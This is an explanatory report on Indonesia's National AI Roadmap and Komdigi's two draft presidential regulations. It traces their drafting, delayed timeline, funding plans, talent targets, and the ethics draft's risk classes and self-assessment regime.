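# Indonesia's National AI Roadmap and Planned AI Regulation under the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi)

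## What is Komdigi, and how did its AI roadmap lead to draft presidential regulations?

Indonesia's National AI Roadmap is a government plan for developing and governing artificial intelligence in the country. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) published a draft in August 2025 as a 179-page white paper and asked the public to comment on both the draft and a set of proposed AI ethics guidelines. The ministry then began turning the two documents into presidential regulations (*peraturan presiden*, or Perpres), which are binding rules that the president issues without a vote in parliament. It expected to finish in September 2025. As of 17 November 2026, no news outlet had reported that the president had signed either regulation, and Indonesia was still relying on non-binding guidance from 2023 and on general laws about electronic systems and personal data.

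Komdigi was called Kominfo until late 2024, when President Prabowo Subianto took office and reorganised it. Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Perpres Nomor 174 Tahun 2024* (2024), the presidential regulation that founded Komdigi, set up several directorates, including one for the "digital ecosystem". Its head, Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, has often presented the AI drafts in public. The minister, Meutya Hafid, is a former television journalist who chaired Commission I, the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry, before she joined the cabinet. Most of the deadlines in this account came from her deputy, Nezar Patria, a former editor of The Jakarta Post.

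### Before 2025

The National AI Strategy 2020–2045, the roadmap's predecessor, came out more than two years before ChatGPT. The ministry says it needs a new plan mainly because generative AI has since changed the field so quickly that the strategy's direction needed adjusting. Nandini, who drafts legislation in Komdigi's legal bureau, gave this explanation in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, an undated reply to a university student's written questions. The reply is one of the fullest official accounts of why the ministry chose the instruments it did. The strategy remains in place, and Indonesia's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), lists the roadmap as a way of putting it into operation.

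The ministry had addressed AI ethics in Circular Letter 9/2023. Its principles include accountability, transparency, fairness, security and respect for human rights, according to Budiman (2026), in *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a briefing from parliament's research centre. Budiman writes that the circular obliges operators of electronic systems, the companies and bodies behind online services, to be open about how they handle data and make automated decisions. "Obliges" is too strong, because the circular contains no sanctions and has only limited normative force, as Nandini concedes.

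The general laws have more bite, though parliament did not write them with AI in mind. Budiman goes through three:

- The Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008, which parliament last amended in 2024, makes operators responsible for the reliability and security of their systems.
- The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 covers the data that AI systems collect and process.
- The Copyright Law of 2014 does not settle who owns, or answers for, a work that an AI system produced.

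The ministry already has some power to act under these laws. In January 2026, with no AI regulation in force, Komdigi temporarily cut off access to the chatbot Grok after people used it to make and spread pornographic content. The case for new rules therefore rests more on the need for common standards than on any lack of power. Budiman worries that without such rules, each sector will build AI systems to its own standards and its own idea of ethics.

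### Why a presidential regulation

Law 12 of 2011 ranks Indonesia's legal instruments. The constitution and the decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly come first, followed by laws, government regulations, presidential regulations, and the regulations of provinces and districts. Ministerial regulations and circulars are not in the ranking, but the law recognises ministerial regulations as binding when a higher rule calls for them or when the minister acts within the ministry's powers.

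| Instrument | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Parliament together with the president | Personal Data Protection Law (2022) |
| Government regulation | The president, to carry out a law | Regulation 17/2025 on protecting children in electronic systems |
| Presidential regulation | The president | The two AI drafts |
| Ministerial regulation | A minister | Kominfo's strategic plan for 2020–2024, which did not mention AI |
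| Circular | A minister, as guidance | Circular Letter 9/2023 on AI ethics |

Komdigi's claim that a presidential regulation is more binding than its circular is partly about rank and partly about which institutions it covers. Nezar said the new regulation "can apply in all institutions", according to *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*, an article on the Indonesian news site VOI. This wider coverage is probably the more important difference in practice. A circular from the communications minister does not bind the health ministry or the police, whereas a presidential regulation can bind the whole executive.

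A presidential regulation may not contradict a law. Law 12/2011 allows only laws and regional regulations to set criminal penalties, so the president cannot create a new AI crime through a presidential regulation.

The ministry started with a circular mostly for speed. Nandini calls soft law a "regulatory shock absorber" that lets a ministry respond while it works through the slower stages of making binding rules. At the time of the reply, Komdigi planned to regulate AI through the two presidential regulations and had no plan to amend the electronic transactions law to cover it.

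### How Komdigi made the drafts

VOI's *Komdigi Launches AI Policy Dialogue Country Report* says the Indonesian and UK governments jointly produced a study of AI in Indonesia as a foundation for the roadmap, drawing on discussions with industry, universities and officials.

A task force of 443 people from government, academia, industry, civil society and the media did the drafting, according to a ministry figure reported by the state news agency, Antara News (2025). They worked in seven groups, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. The headcount suggests that the ministry invited a wide range of people, but it is weaker evidence of how much any of them shaped the text. VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed* (2025) reports that on 7 August 2025 Nezar said the ministry had finished preparing the roadmap and the regulation and would consult the public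 next.

Some participants had a commercial stake. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia eyes sovereign AI fund to drive development, document shows* (2025) reported that the Chinese technology company Huawei and GoTo, Indonesia's largest technology company, contributed to the white paper. KORIKA, which brings together AI researchers and industry, also played an important part in the drafting, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025).

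Komdigi opened the public consultation with a notice dated 8 August 2025, according to a submission from BSA, a software industry association. Anyone could download the white paper, the ethics guidelines and a response form, and return comments by 22 August. Two weeks is a short time to review a 179-page white paper and the guidelines. Komdigi later extended the deadline to 29 August, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025).

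The usual figure for responses to the public consultation, more than 400 formal submissions, is plausible but second-hand. Werner (2025), in *Indonesia Launches Public Consultation on National AI Roadmap and Ethics Guidelines*, attributes it to a Komdigi report of September 2025. An AI-assisted case study by the network Apolitical gives the same number without a source. Both also give 22 August as the closing date, missing the extension. The figure doesn't show who responded or what the ministry changed as a result.

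### The deadlines

Komdigi first aimed to finish the roadmap in July 2025. On 21 July, Nezar said it was "not delayed" because July had only been the deadline for stakeholder discussions, and the public test would follow in August, according to VOI's *Komdigi Calls To Conduct Public Test Roadmap AI In August*. Antara News' *Legislative review of draft AI regulation likely by Aug* (2025) reports that a ministry expert, R. Wijaya Kusumawardhana, expected the draft regulation to enter the legislative process in July or August. He left open whether it would be a presidential regulation or something higher.

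The government then aimed for September, but it gradually scaled back what it expected to complete by then. In late July, it wanted to finalise and issue the regulation by September, according to Raidi's *Indonesia to Finalize Presidential Regulation on AI* (2025). By 29 August, Nezar was saying that the draft would be done in September. On 25 September, he hoped only to begin "harmonisation" by the end of the month, according to Antara News' *Indonesia's AI regulation set for harmonization in late September* (2025).

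During harmonisation, the government checks that a draft does not conflict or overlap with existing rules. The Ministry of Law runs this check, and under Kementerian Hukum's *Permenkum No 7 Tahun 2026* (2026) a formal letter certifies that it is complete. The draft then goes to the State Secretariat, the ministry that prepares documents for the president to sign. Most of the legal procedure was therefore still to come at the end of the month in which Komdigi had planned to finish.

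By 29 October 2025, the rules had been delayed until 2026, according to the headline of a report on the website of APSN (2025), a regional solidarity network. In May 2026, the white paper and the ethics guidelines were still awaiting final sign-off (The Jakarta Post, *Energizing Indonesia's rise as an AI contender*, 2026). On 11 June, Meutya announced that her ministry had sent an updated draft to the State Secretariat and was aiming for release in 2026 (Antara News, *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology*, 2026). In October, a Komdigi official still described the ethics regulation as a draft (Eko S, *Pemerintah Dorong Keamanan Siber dan Etika AI*, 2026).

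| Target or stage | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap finished in July 2025 | Komdigi moved the public test to August | VOI |
| Draft regulation in the legislative process by August 2025 | Harmonisation had not begun by 25 September | Antara News, Antara News |
| Regulation issued by September 2025 | Komdigi cut the goal to starting harmonisation | Raidi, Antara News |
| Completion before the end of 2025 | The rules slipped into 2026 | APSN |
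| State Secretariat finalising the texts for signing, early 2026 | Sign-off still pending in May | Apolitical, The Jakarta Post |
| Release in 2026, announced on 11 June after submission to the State Secretariat | Ethics regulation still a draft on 22 October; no reported signature by 17 November | Antara News, Eko S |

### Reasons for the delay

The ministry gave procedural reasons for the 2025 delays, citing more discussion, a longer consultation, and then harmonisation. None of these was surprising, since every presidential regulation has to go through harmonisation, and the original timetable seems never to have been realistic.

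The only substantive explanation for the delay came from Meutya in June 2026, when she said the ministry had consulted several companies in the United States and adjusted the draft. Juwita (2026) ran under the headline *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*. The two accounts are compatible, since what a ministry calls consultation can look like pressure to outsiders. In the Antara account, Meutya did not say when the talks took place or what had changed in the draft, so it is hard to know how much of the delay they explain.

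### When did the drafts reach the State Secretariat?

The draft regulations may have been submitted in October 2025 or June 2026, but June 2026 is much better supported. The minister announced the submission herself, and Juwita reported two weeks later that the State Secretariat had the drafts.

But the June submission may not have been the first. An AI-assisted Apolitical case study places the documents at the State Secretariat in early 2026, and Antara described the draft Meutya sent in June as "updated". Most likely, the ministry submitted an earlier version, revised it after talking to the American companies, and submitted the revised version by June. This inference deserves only moderate confidence because it rests on the case study and the word "updated". A first submission in October 2025 is possible, but harmonisation would have had to start and finish within about five weeks.

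### One regulation or two?

As far as the record shows, there are two draft presidential regulations, one for the roadmap and one on AI ethics. In the summer of 2025, Nezar spoke of only one presidential regulation alongside the roadmap, which was a policy document. By 16 September, the roadmap was to have its own presidential regulation as well, and VOI described the other draft as dealing with "safety and security". According to Nandini's reply, the draft on AI ethics is meant to promote responsible use through safety and security measures, so it is almost certainly the draft VOI described, not a third one.

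Antara's June 2026 report again made the number of drafts unclear by referring to "the draft regulation" in the singular. Juwita counted two that month, one on ethics and one on the roadmap for 2026–2029. In September, Nezar still named the roadmap and the ethics rules separately, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). The two could conceivably be merged later, but no official has announced this.

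The delay has shortened the time the roadmap will cover. Nandini's reply gives the draft's period as 2026–2029 in most places but as 2025–2029 in one, apparently left over from an earlier version. Nezar argued in September 2026 that a plan of about five years suits a fast-moving technology better than a ten-year plan. If the president signs in 2027, the regulation will run for three years at most.

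### Status in November 2026

Through the second half of 2026, officials still described the rules as forthcoming. On 17 July the government was still preparing both the roadmap and the ethics rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). Meutya had said in June that the draft was complete, but a ministry can finish its work on a text long before the whole government adopts it. In October Irma Handayani, who leads Komdigi's AI regulation team, was explaining how the ethics draft would sort AI systems by risk.

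The latest evidence is indirect. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that on 17 November Dave Laksono, deputy chair of Commission I, told parliament's legislation body that Indonesia still had no rules specific to AI. Dave was arguing for a separate AI law, so his remark does not strictly rule out a signed presidential regulation, but it would have been strange if the president had just signed one. About six weeks then remained to meet Meutya's target of release in 2026.

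## What do the white paper and the draft roadmap regulation propose?

The August 2025 white paper looks ahead to 2045, the centenary of independence, by which time the government wants Indonesia to be a high-income country. The draft roadmap regulation of 2026 runs only to 2029, and its main purpose is to get ministries and regional governments to use AI. The draft keeps much of the white paper, including a proposed state investment fund for AI, but it puts President Prabowo's priority programmes at the centre, whereas in the white paper they were one set of uses among many.

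### The 2025 white paper

Komdigi split the years to 2045 into a short term (2025–2027), a medium term (2028–2035) and a long term (2035–2045), according to Azhar's article *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap* on the public-sector news site GovInsider. The OECD database entry, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, also gives priorities for 2025–2029, the years of the current national development plan. Nearly two years into the short term, no regulation has been signed.

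Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs closes consultation* (2025) lists the plan's seven areas of work: policy, ethics, talent, infrastructure and data, research and industrial innovation, investment and financing, and use cases. In *From Vision to Trust*, the consultant Ghani Fakkar counts eight building blocks but names the same seven. He also notes that the ethics guidelines form an appendix.

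The use cases fall into ten priority sectors, which two Boston Consulting Group partners set out in The Jakarta Post:

- food security
- health
- education
- the economy and finance
- reform of the bureaucracy
- politics, law and security
- energy
- the environment and natural resources
- housing, transport, logistics and infrastructure
- the arts, culture and creative industries

The list covers most of what a government does, so it does little to establish what comes first. The 2020 strategy had only five priority sectors, and *AI roadmap to support national priority programs* (Arda and Adji, 2026) still gives nearly the same five. The white paper's eight "quick win" projects might narrow the priorities, but the two consultants mention them without naming any.

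AI was to be used first in public services, in 2025–2027. Azhar's examples include early detection of disease, better distribution of medicines and vaccines, automated marking in schools, chatbots for government services and smart traffic systems. APSN mentions uses closer to the president's agenda, including forecasting crop yields to support food self-sufficiency and tracking the financial reports of the "Red-White" cooperatives, a government programme for villages.

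### Targets for talent and computing

The white paper's firmest numbers are for AI talent. Komdigi wants Indonesia to produce 100,000 "AI talents" a year, but Azhar reports that 70% of them would be end users, who use AI tools without building them. The other 30% would be developers, of whom only 30% would be specialists and the rest practitioners. Meeting the target would therefore add about 9,000 specialists and 21,000 practitioners a year.

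Even the headline target is small compared with the shortage of digital workers. Koh (2026), in *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #3*, a report on a meeting held in Jakarta in May 2025, cites an estimate that Indonesia will be 2.5 million digital professionals short by 2030. Closing the gap would mean training about 1.3 million people a year. The comparison is loose because many digital jobs don't require AI skills, but meeting the full target for five years would still train only half a million people.

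Komdigi also wants 20 million citizens, about 7% of the population, to be AI-literate by 2029. Azhar gives no test for who counts as literate, so the ministry could probably reach the number with short online courses. Manoj Menon, head of the consultancy Twimbit, warned against roughly this approach and called for "quality education, not just quick courses", according to Asia News Network's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*.

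The ministry's computing plan includes high-performance computers, AI chips, a national cloud in "sovereign" data centres, and green data centres that the state would develop with private partners, but it has no published target. Neither Azhar nor The Jakarta Post reports how many chips or how much capacity the ministry wants, so its cost is hard to estimate.

### The sovereign AI fund and the state budget

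The sovereign AI fund would invest in strategic AI projects and be managed mainly by Danantara, Indonesia's new sovereign wealth fund. Danantara controls more than $900 billion in assets, according to The Jakarta Post, but much of that is stakes in state-owned companies, so the figure is a poor guide to how much it could spend on AI. The white paper schedules the fund's creation for 2027–2029 but does not specify an amount.

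Danantara would also arrange blended finance, which uses public money to cover some of the risk and attract private investors. The rest of the scheme consists of public-private partnerships and fiscal incentives for domestic AI investors.

Accounts differ on how much the state would pay. Universitas Gadjah Mada, a public university in Yogyakarta, describes the state budget as the main source of funding for national innovation under the white paper, while The Jakarta Post describes a public-private model. Azhar's account of the phases probably reconciles the two. Early money would go to basic research, public-sector pilots, data and computing, which private investors seldom want to fund. Later money would go to companies, universities and start-ups, and industry and foreign investors would provide a larger share of the funding over two decades.

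In October 2025, Hosea Immanuel, a researcher at Universitas Gadjah Mada's Center for Digital Society, said the fund had no legal framework and no clear plan for its sources of money, financing schemes or returns, according to the university's *Sovereign AI Fund and Regulatory Challenges* (2025). A signed presidential regulation would partly answer the legal objection. The planning objection looks as strong as it did then, because no published account of the 2026 draft gives the fund's size or the source of its first money.

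### Iradat Wirid's assessment

Iradat Wirid, who studies digital transformation at the same centre, was more welcoming about the white paper in August 2025. He liked that it treated AI as a social and cultural matter as well as an economic one, and he hoped it would stop ministries from working at cross purposes. But he thought Indonesia was not yet ready, and that the government should put people's skills and understanding ahead of the technology, Universitas Gadjah Mada reports.

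Wirid's worry was partly political. Deepfakes had already been a problem in the last election, and he thought they could set off new conflicts among people who had never learned to question them. In his view, blocking and moderating content would not build "natural immunity". He also pointed out that digital infrastructure is concentrated on Java, especially in Jakarta, so AI could widen the gap with other regions.

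The ministry's publications mostly support what he says. Fixed broadband reached only 21% of households in 2024, and 5G covered about 4% of settled areas in 2025, according to the ministry's strategic plan (Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital, 2025). *Kajian Strategi Pengembangan Talenta AI di Indonesia*, a Komdigi study by Pahlevi, Nugroho and colleagues (2026), lists several obstacles to training AI workers, including too few qualified teachers, weak basic skills in science and mathematics, and low spending on research. Komdigi can't fix most of these on its own, since other ministries oversee schools and universities.

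### What the 2026 draft keeps and changes

The draft regulation became public mainly through Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026), whose reporter saw the text in June, and an undated summary by Fitrianggraeni and Putri, lawyers at the Indonesian firm Anggraeni and Partners. The reporter and the lawyers may have read different versions. The government finished its inter-ministerial review by late July, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026), so some details could have changed since.

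| Subject | 2025 white paper | 2026 draft regulation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To 2045, with priorities for 2025–2029 | 2026–2029 | Azhar, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, Reuters |
| Main uses | Ten sectors, eight "quick wins" | The president's priority programmes, fast-track projects | The Jakarta Post, Reuters, Fitrianggraeni and Putri |
| Sovereign AI fund | Mainly under Danantara | Mainly under Danantara | The Jakarta Post, Reuters |
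| Fiscal incentives | For domestic AI investors | For AI researchers | The Jakarta Post, Reuters |
| Coordination | A National AI Coordination Task Force | The same body, with the Komdigi minister in charge | *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, Fitrianggraeni and Putri |

The apparent move from incentives for investors to incentives for researchers may only reflect what each journalist picked out.

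The draft emphasises using AI in priority programmes such as free meals, which cost about $15 billion. AI would help design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene, predict demand for food and detect irregularities. The programme needs better oversight. Tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025, and the head of the programme lost the job and was under arrest by June 2026, Reuters reports. But detecting irregularities this way depends on kitchens supplying honest data and on someone acting on the warnings, and the published accounts of the draft cover neither. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University, told Reuters that the government could use AI in its programmes if it had an organised roadmap, but that so far "it's all rhetoric" on execution.

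The draft also includes an estimate that AI could raise GDP by 12%, or $366 billion, by 2030. This estimate deserves considerable scepticism. The two figures imply an economy of about $3 trillion in 2030, roughly double its present size. Boston Consulting Group's 2025 estimate for Southeast Asian countries was far lower, at 2.3% to 3.1% of GDP by 2027, though over a shorter period.

Article 9 would create the National AI Coordination Task Force to monitor and evaluate the roadmap and to keep ministries from issuing overlapping rules. It would also align technical standards so that government bodies can exchange data securely. The Komdigi minister would lead it, and other ministries, academics, associations and civil society would take part. It is separate from the 443-member task force that drafted the white paper.

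The white paper already included the idea, along with measurable indicators and periodic evaluations. The legal footing is new, and it matters because one minister ordinarily can't give orders to another. Even so, Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe duties to monitor, propose and coordinate, but mention no power to overrule a ministry or withhold its money, so a lot would depend on whether the president backs the chair.

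The draft regulation would require investors to include a plan for developing local talent in every "strategic investment". It also provides for industrial research centres and for sandboxes, shared environments where companies can test new technology under supervision before releasing it widely. The white paper already included a sandbox open to all sectors, and the Health Ministry has run one for telemedicine, according to Koh.

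The talent condition could have a large effect or almost none, depending on what makes an investment strategic, how many people a plan must cover, and what happens to an investor who ignores the condition. Fitrianggraeni and Putri don't specify any of these. Indonesia is also competing with Malaysia and Singapore for the same data centres, which gives officials a reason to accept thin plans. Wahyudi Djafar, who wrote parts of the draft, told Reuters that Meta, IBM and Microsoft, all potential investors, had contributed to it.

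### Following one fast-track project

The fast-track projects include predicting food prices, screening for tuberculosis, and detecting hoaxes. They are probably the successors of the white paper's "quick wins", though no source links the two lists.

Tuberculosis screening has the clearest aim, which is to find people who may have the disease. The "multimodal" system would combine several kinds of data, such as X-ray images and patient records. Reuters reports that AI would also analyse results from the government's free health checks.

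Fitrianggraeni and Putri list the ministries of health, social affairs and basic education as participants in the fast-track programme, with Indonesian experts abroad as mentors, but they don't assign projects to ministries. The Health Ministry is the obvious owner of this project, though that is an inference. It could also use its sandbox to address concerns participants raised at the Jakarta roundtable about the accuracy of clinical AI tools and the confidentiality of medical records.

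The sovereign AI fund is poorly suited to paying for free screening, because it may not exist before 2029 and the screening would earn investors no return. The state budget is a more likely source, since the white paper's first phase of financing covered public-sector pilots. Neither Reuters nor the two lawyers report a cost, a budget line, a deadline or a number of people to screen, so on that evidence a pilot in a few clinics would be enough to comply.

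The other two projects are even vaguer. The lawyers don't name an agriculture or trade ministry for the food price project. They also don't assign hoax detection to Komdigi, though it seems the natural choice.

### Programmes already running

Komdigi launched the Indonesia AI Center of Excellence with Nvidia and Cisco on 11 July 2025, about a month before it published the white paper. *Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push* (Suhenda, 2025) reports that Nezar called the centre an "implementation arm" for the coming roadmap. The centre's planned work includes ethical audits, safety standards, scholarships, and raising and managing money for projects. The funding work could overlap with Danantara's role. Experts complained at the time that the government was promoting AI faster than it was protecting users.

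The AI Talent Factory has also gone ahead. On 17 April 2026, Komdigi and Universitas Gadjah Mada held a workshop where 98 students and 28 mentors from three universities worked on practical uses of AI, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada's *Indonesia Launches AI Talent Factory Workshop*. One workshop is a poor measure of a whole programme, but it would be very hard to provide a mentor for every three or four students when teaching 100,000 people a year.

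Open courses are more likely to train larger numbers of people. Komdigi has offered free digital training through its Digital Talent Scholarship since 2019, and Pahlevi and colleagues list two other AI training programmes, elevAIte and Bangkit Academy. None of this training needs the president's signature, but the parts of the plan that would bind people outside Komdigi do, mainly the instructions to other ministries and the talent condition on investors.

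## How strict would the draft AI ethics regulation be?

The draft ethics regulation would put duties on almost everyone who builds, sells or runs AI in Indonesia. But companies would mostly check their own compliance, and the draft sets no penalties. The fullest public guide to the 27 January 2026 version is Nusantara Legal Partnership's *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary the Jakarta law firm published on the legal site Mondaq. Komdigi had updated the draft by June, so parts of the January text may have changed.

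### Who would have to comply

Makarim's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a briefing by another Jakarta law firm, lists four kinds of "sectoral actor". Data providers supply material for training and testing models. Developers design, train or substantially modify models. System providers offer access to models or build them into products, and operators run them in a particular setting, such as a factory or a government office. One organisation can have several roles. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and retrains it on its own scans would probably be both a developer and an operator.

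The draft also covers ministries and agencies, which it defines broadly enough to include parliament, the courts and regional governments. Ordinary users would have to use AI responsibly, but the draft sets no detailed safeguards for them.

The draft would make the nine ethical principles in Circular Letter 9/2023 compulsory. Sectoral actors would also need safeguards under eight headings, including transparency, fairness, security and human control. These headings are so general that a company could probably satisfy several of them with a well-written policy document.

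A ministerial regulation in force since October 2025 already requires businesses registered for AI-based programming to adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics, according to the American law firm MoFo. The draft would apply to businesses well beyond that category.

### The three risk classes

Article 6 divides uses of AI into three classes, and Article 7 defines them.

| Class | Definition | Examples |
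|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition that monitors the public without a legal basis; public social scoring |
| High | Uses "specific" personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, essential public services, jobs, health, education, law enforcement or access to finance | Support for medical diagnosis; credit assessments |
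| Low | Poses little or no threat to human rights or public safety | Chatbots that give office hours; product recommendations in online shops |

"Specific" personal data includes health, biometric, genetic and financial data, criminal records and data about children. A system can therefore be high-risk solely because of the data it uses. Read literally, Article 7 would put an app that categorizes household spending in the same class as software that helps diagnose disease.

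The risk classes closely resemble the European Union's. The EU's original proposal had four, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021). Indonesia's draft leaves out the "limited risk" class between high and low. The examples are also similar. *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists product suggestions and customer-service chatbots among the uses that face few or no rules under the EU AI Act.

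But the draft's risk classes only determine which systems carry heavier duties. The draft is still light-touch about who checks compliance and what happens to those who fail. Noer and Putra (2026), researchers at Universitas Gadjah Mada, call this combination a "middle path" in *Consolidation Without Completion*. They say the draft takes its classes from the EU but relies more on self-assessment and voluntary compliance.

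### Self-assessment, reporting and supervision

Article 9 requires ministries, agencies and sectoral actors to monitor and evaluate how they apply AI ethics. It provides four ways to do so:

- **Self-assessment.** Companies review their own systems for bias, accountability, privacy and social risks.
- **Incident reporting.** A ministry or agency receives complaints about alleged ethics violations and may forward them to the company.
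- **Sectoral reporting.** Ministries and agencies report regularly on AI in their own fields, such as health or finance.
- **An integrated monitoring system.** The responsible ministry builds and runs a shared system, for which the draft gives no detailed technical requirements.

Self-assessment would probably take the form of a questionnaire. The one in the 2025 ethics guidelines covers, for example, whether users can understand how a system reaches its decisions, according to *Building trust in the algorithm* (2026), an article by ABNR, a third Jakarta law firm. Companies would report their answers periodically to the relevant ministry, write Fitrianggraeni and Putri, who worked from a version titled 2025. In *Indonesia* (2026), a guide to the country's AI rules, ABNR lawyers Gunadi, Timur and Miyata write that a formal audit requirement looks unlikely, partly because the 2025 guidelines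 emphasise self-assessment.

Much therefore depends on the sector ministries and regulators. The financial regulator, OJK, is well ahead. ABNR reports that OJK's guide for banks already classifies AI systems by risk along EU lines and calls for human oversight throughout. The Press Council has rules for journalism, and seven ministers have issued a joint decree on AI in education. A company in a field with no such guidance would have to wait for its ministry to write some, or guess what "fairness" requires.

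Article 10 exempts two kinds of activity from monitoring and evaluation, provided that they comply with other laws. These are AI for strategic and sensitive matters of defence and security, and non-commercial testing, development and research. According to the Mondaq account, both would still have to follow the ethical principles.

Under Article 11, ministries, agencies and sectoral actors would have up to two years to prepare. If the president signed the regulation in early 2027, they could take until early in 2029, the roadmap's last year. Article 13 says the communications ministry "may" set up a National AI Ethics Forum to help coordinate the work, so the forum is optional.

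### Bans, labels and penalties

Lawyers' summaries differ on whether the draft bans "unacceptable" uses. Makarim says such systems "are prohibited", while the Mondaq summary presents Article 7 as a definition and mentions no ban. Both give the same classes and nearly the same examples, so they probably rest on the same text or very similar ones. A ban is the natural meaning of "unacceptable", and I would be surprised if the ministry intended anything else, but the published summaries do not show whether any article forbids these uses.

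Even a clear ban would have a large gap. Under the draft, face recognition in public is unacceptable only "without a legal basis", so an agency could make it acceptable by obtaining one. Article 10 could also exempt security agencies from monitoring, and they are among the most likely users of such technology.

The labelling rules are also unsettled. In February, Kuniawan (2026) reported in *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* that the regulation would introduce labels for AI-generated content. In August, Nezar Patria listed labelling among the duties for high-risk AI. The Mondaq summary includes no labelling duty, and Gunadi and colleagues expect no uniform duty to disclose the use of AI. The most likely outcome is a labelling duty limited to high-risk systems. That limit would suit deepfakes poorly, because people can make them with general-purpose image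 generators, which none of the published examples mention.

Makarim found no express sanctions for breaking the rules. A company could still be held liable under existing laws on copyright, electronic transactions and personal data. Someone who suffered harm could also sue under Article 1365 of the Civil Code, but would have to prove an unlawful act, fault, a loss, and a causal link between the act and the loss. Gunadi and colleagues note that consumers have an easier case because consumer law requires the business to disprove fault.

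The regulation might help such claimants indirectly. Breaking a legal rule can count as an unlawful act, so a company that ignored a binding duty on human oversight could find it harder to defend itself. Indonesian courts have decided very few cases about AI, so this is only a possibility.

### Three systems under the draft

Suppose a district office runs a chatbot that gives the office's opening hours, which is one of the draft's examples of low risk. The office would have to apply the general safeguards, which in practice means giving correct information and handling personal data lawfully. It would probably also have to complete a self-assessment, since the published summaries include no exemption for low-risk systems. If the office later let the chatbot read health records to advise people on disability benefits, the system would become high-risk.

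A system that decides which households receive cash transfers is a more serious case. The government plans to use AI for this, according to Noer and Putra. The system would be high-risk both because it uses financial data and because it affects access to an essential public service. Its operator would need a data protection impact assessment under the Personal Data Protection Law, as well as the draft's safeguards and self-assessment. The Mondaq article suggests that operators of high-risk systems may also need bias testing, human oversight, an audit trail and a way to explain decisions, but it presents these measures as lawyers' advice, not as a list from the draft.

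If the social affairs ministry ran the system, it would be both the operator and the sector's supervisor, so it would assess and report on its own work. A family that the system wrongly rejected might also struggle to complain, because the draft defines a user as someone who interacts with the system directly, which here would be the official. The Personal Data Protection Law lets people object to significant decisions made solely by automated means, but the ministry could argue that this right does not apply once an official has approved the system's decision.

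The draft would treat public social scoring as unacceptable. The operator would have to shut the system down if the draft contains a ban, but its obligations are otherwise unclear. The draft would not impose a fine in either case.

The boundary between the last two systems is less clear than the classes suggest. The draft's example of social scoring combines specific personal data to determine who gets access to services, and a cash-transfer system could do the same. The sensible distinction is between assessing a family's need and grading its general behaviour, but the ministry should write that into the text.

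### What officials have emphasised

The ministry began with deliberately mild rules (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia pursues local, softer approach to AI regulation*, December 2023). In January 2024, Nezar called the ethics circular "soft regulation" that could become a basis for higher-level rules, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo sebut surat edaran tata kelola AI jadi pelengkap UU ITE PDP* (2024). By July 2025, he was saying that the new regulation would draw on the EU AI Act and on OECD and UNESCO principles, APSN reports.

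The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025) reported that one of the main debates in October 2025 was which issues the regulation should tackle first. Meutya Hafid chose ethics, safety and security. The emphasis then moved towards growth. Batam News Asia's *Indonesia prepares AI presidential regulation to balance innovation and accountability* (2026) reported in March that the rules would support growth while setting standards on ethics, transparency and risk. In June, Antara News presented Meutya's announcement of the updated draft as an effort to boost productive use of AI.

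Nezar sounded stricter again on 6 August 2026, when he spoke about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making transactions with little human involvement. *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Once an agent acts, a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit." Nezar said AI should support human judgement in high-impact decisions, not replace it. He said algorithms would have to be explainable and auditable, and developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks from the design stage.

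That goes further than the January summaries. The updated draft may be stricter, or Nezar may have been describing aims that later rules will have to meet. His promise of "auditable" algorithms is compatible with the lawyers' expectation that there will be no formal audits, since a system can be auditable even if no one is required to audit it.

### Objections from industry

BSA is a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. In its submission on the earlier guidelines, BSA (2025) asked the government to keep them voluntary, use the OECD's definition of AI, and limit self-assessment to high-risk uses that meet clear and objective criteria. It also wanted each company's duties to match what that company knows. For example, a developer knows how it trained a model, while the company that deploys the model knows how people are using it.

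The January draft makes the principles compulsory, contrary to the first request, though it does distinguish between developers, providers and operators. BSA (2026) responded in February with concerns about the definition of AI, the risk classes, monitoring and incident reporting. Its case on the risk classes looks strong to me. BSA's 2025 test for high risk was whether a system makes consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, credit or healthcare. That test would exclude the household spending app.

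In March, BSA (2026) asked for a public consultation before the president issued the regulation. The government consulted the public on the guidelines in August 2025, and Gunadi and colleagues report that it had discussed the draft with various stakeholders by June 2026. Neither replaces a consultation in which everyone the regulation would bind can comment on its text.

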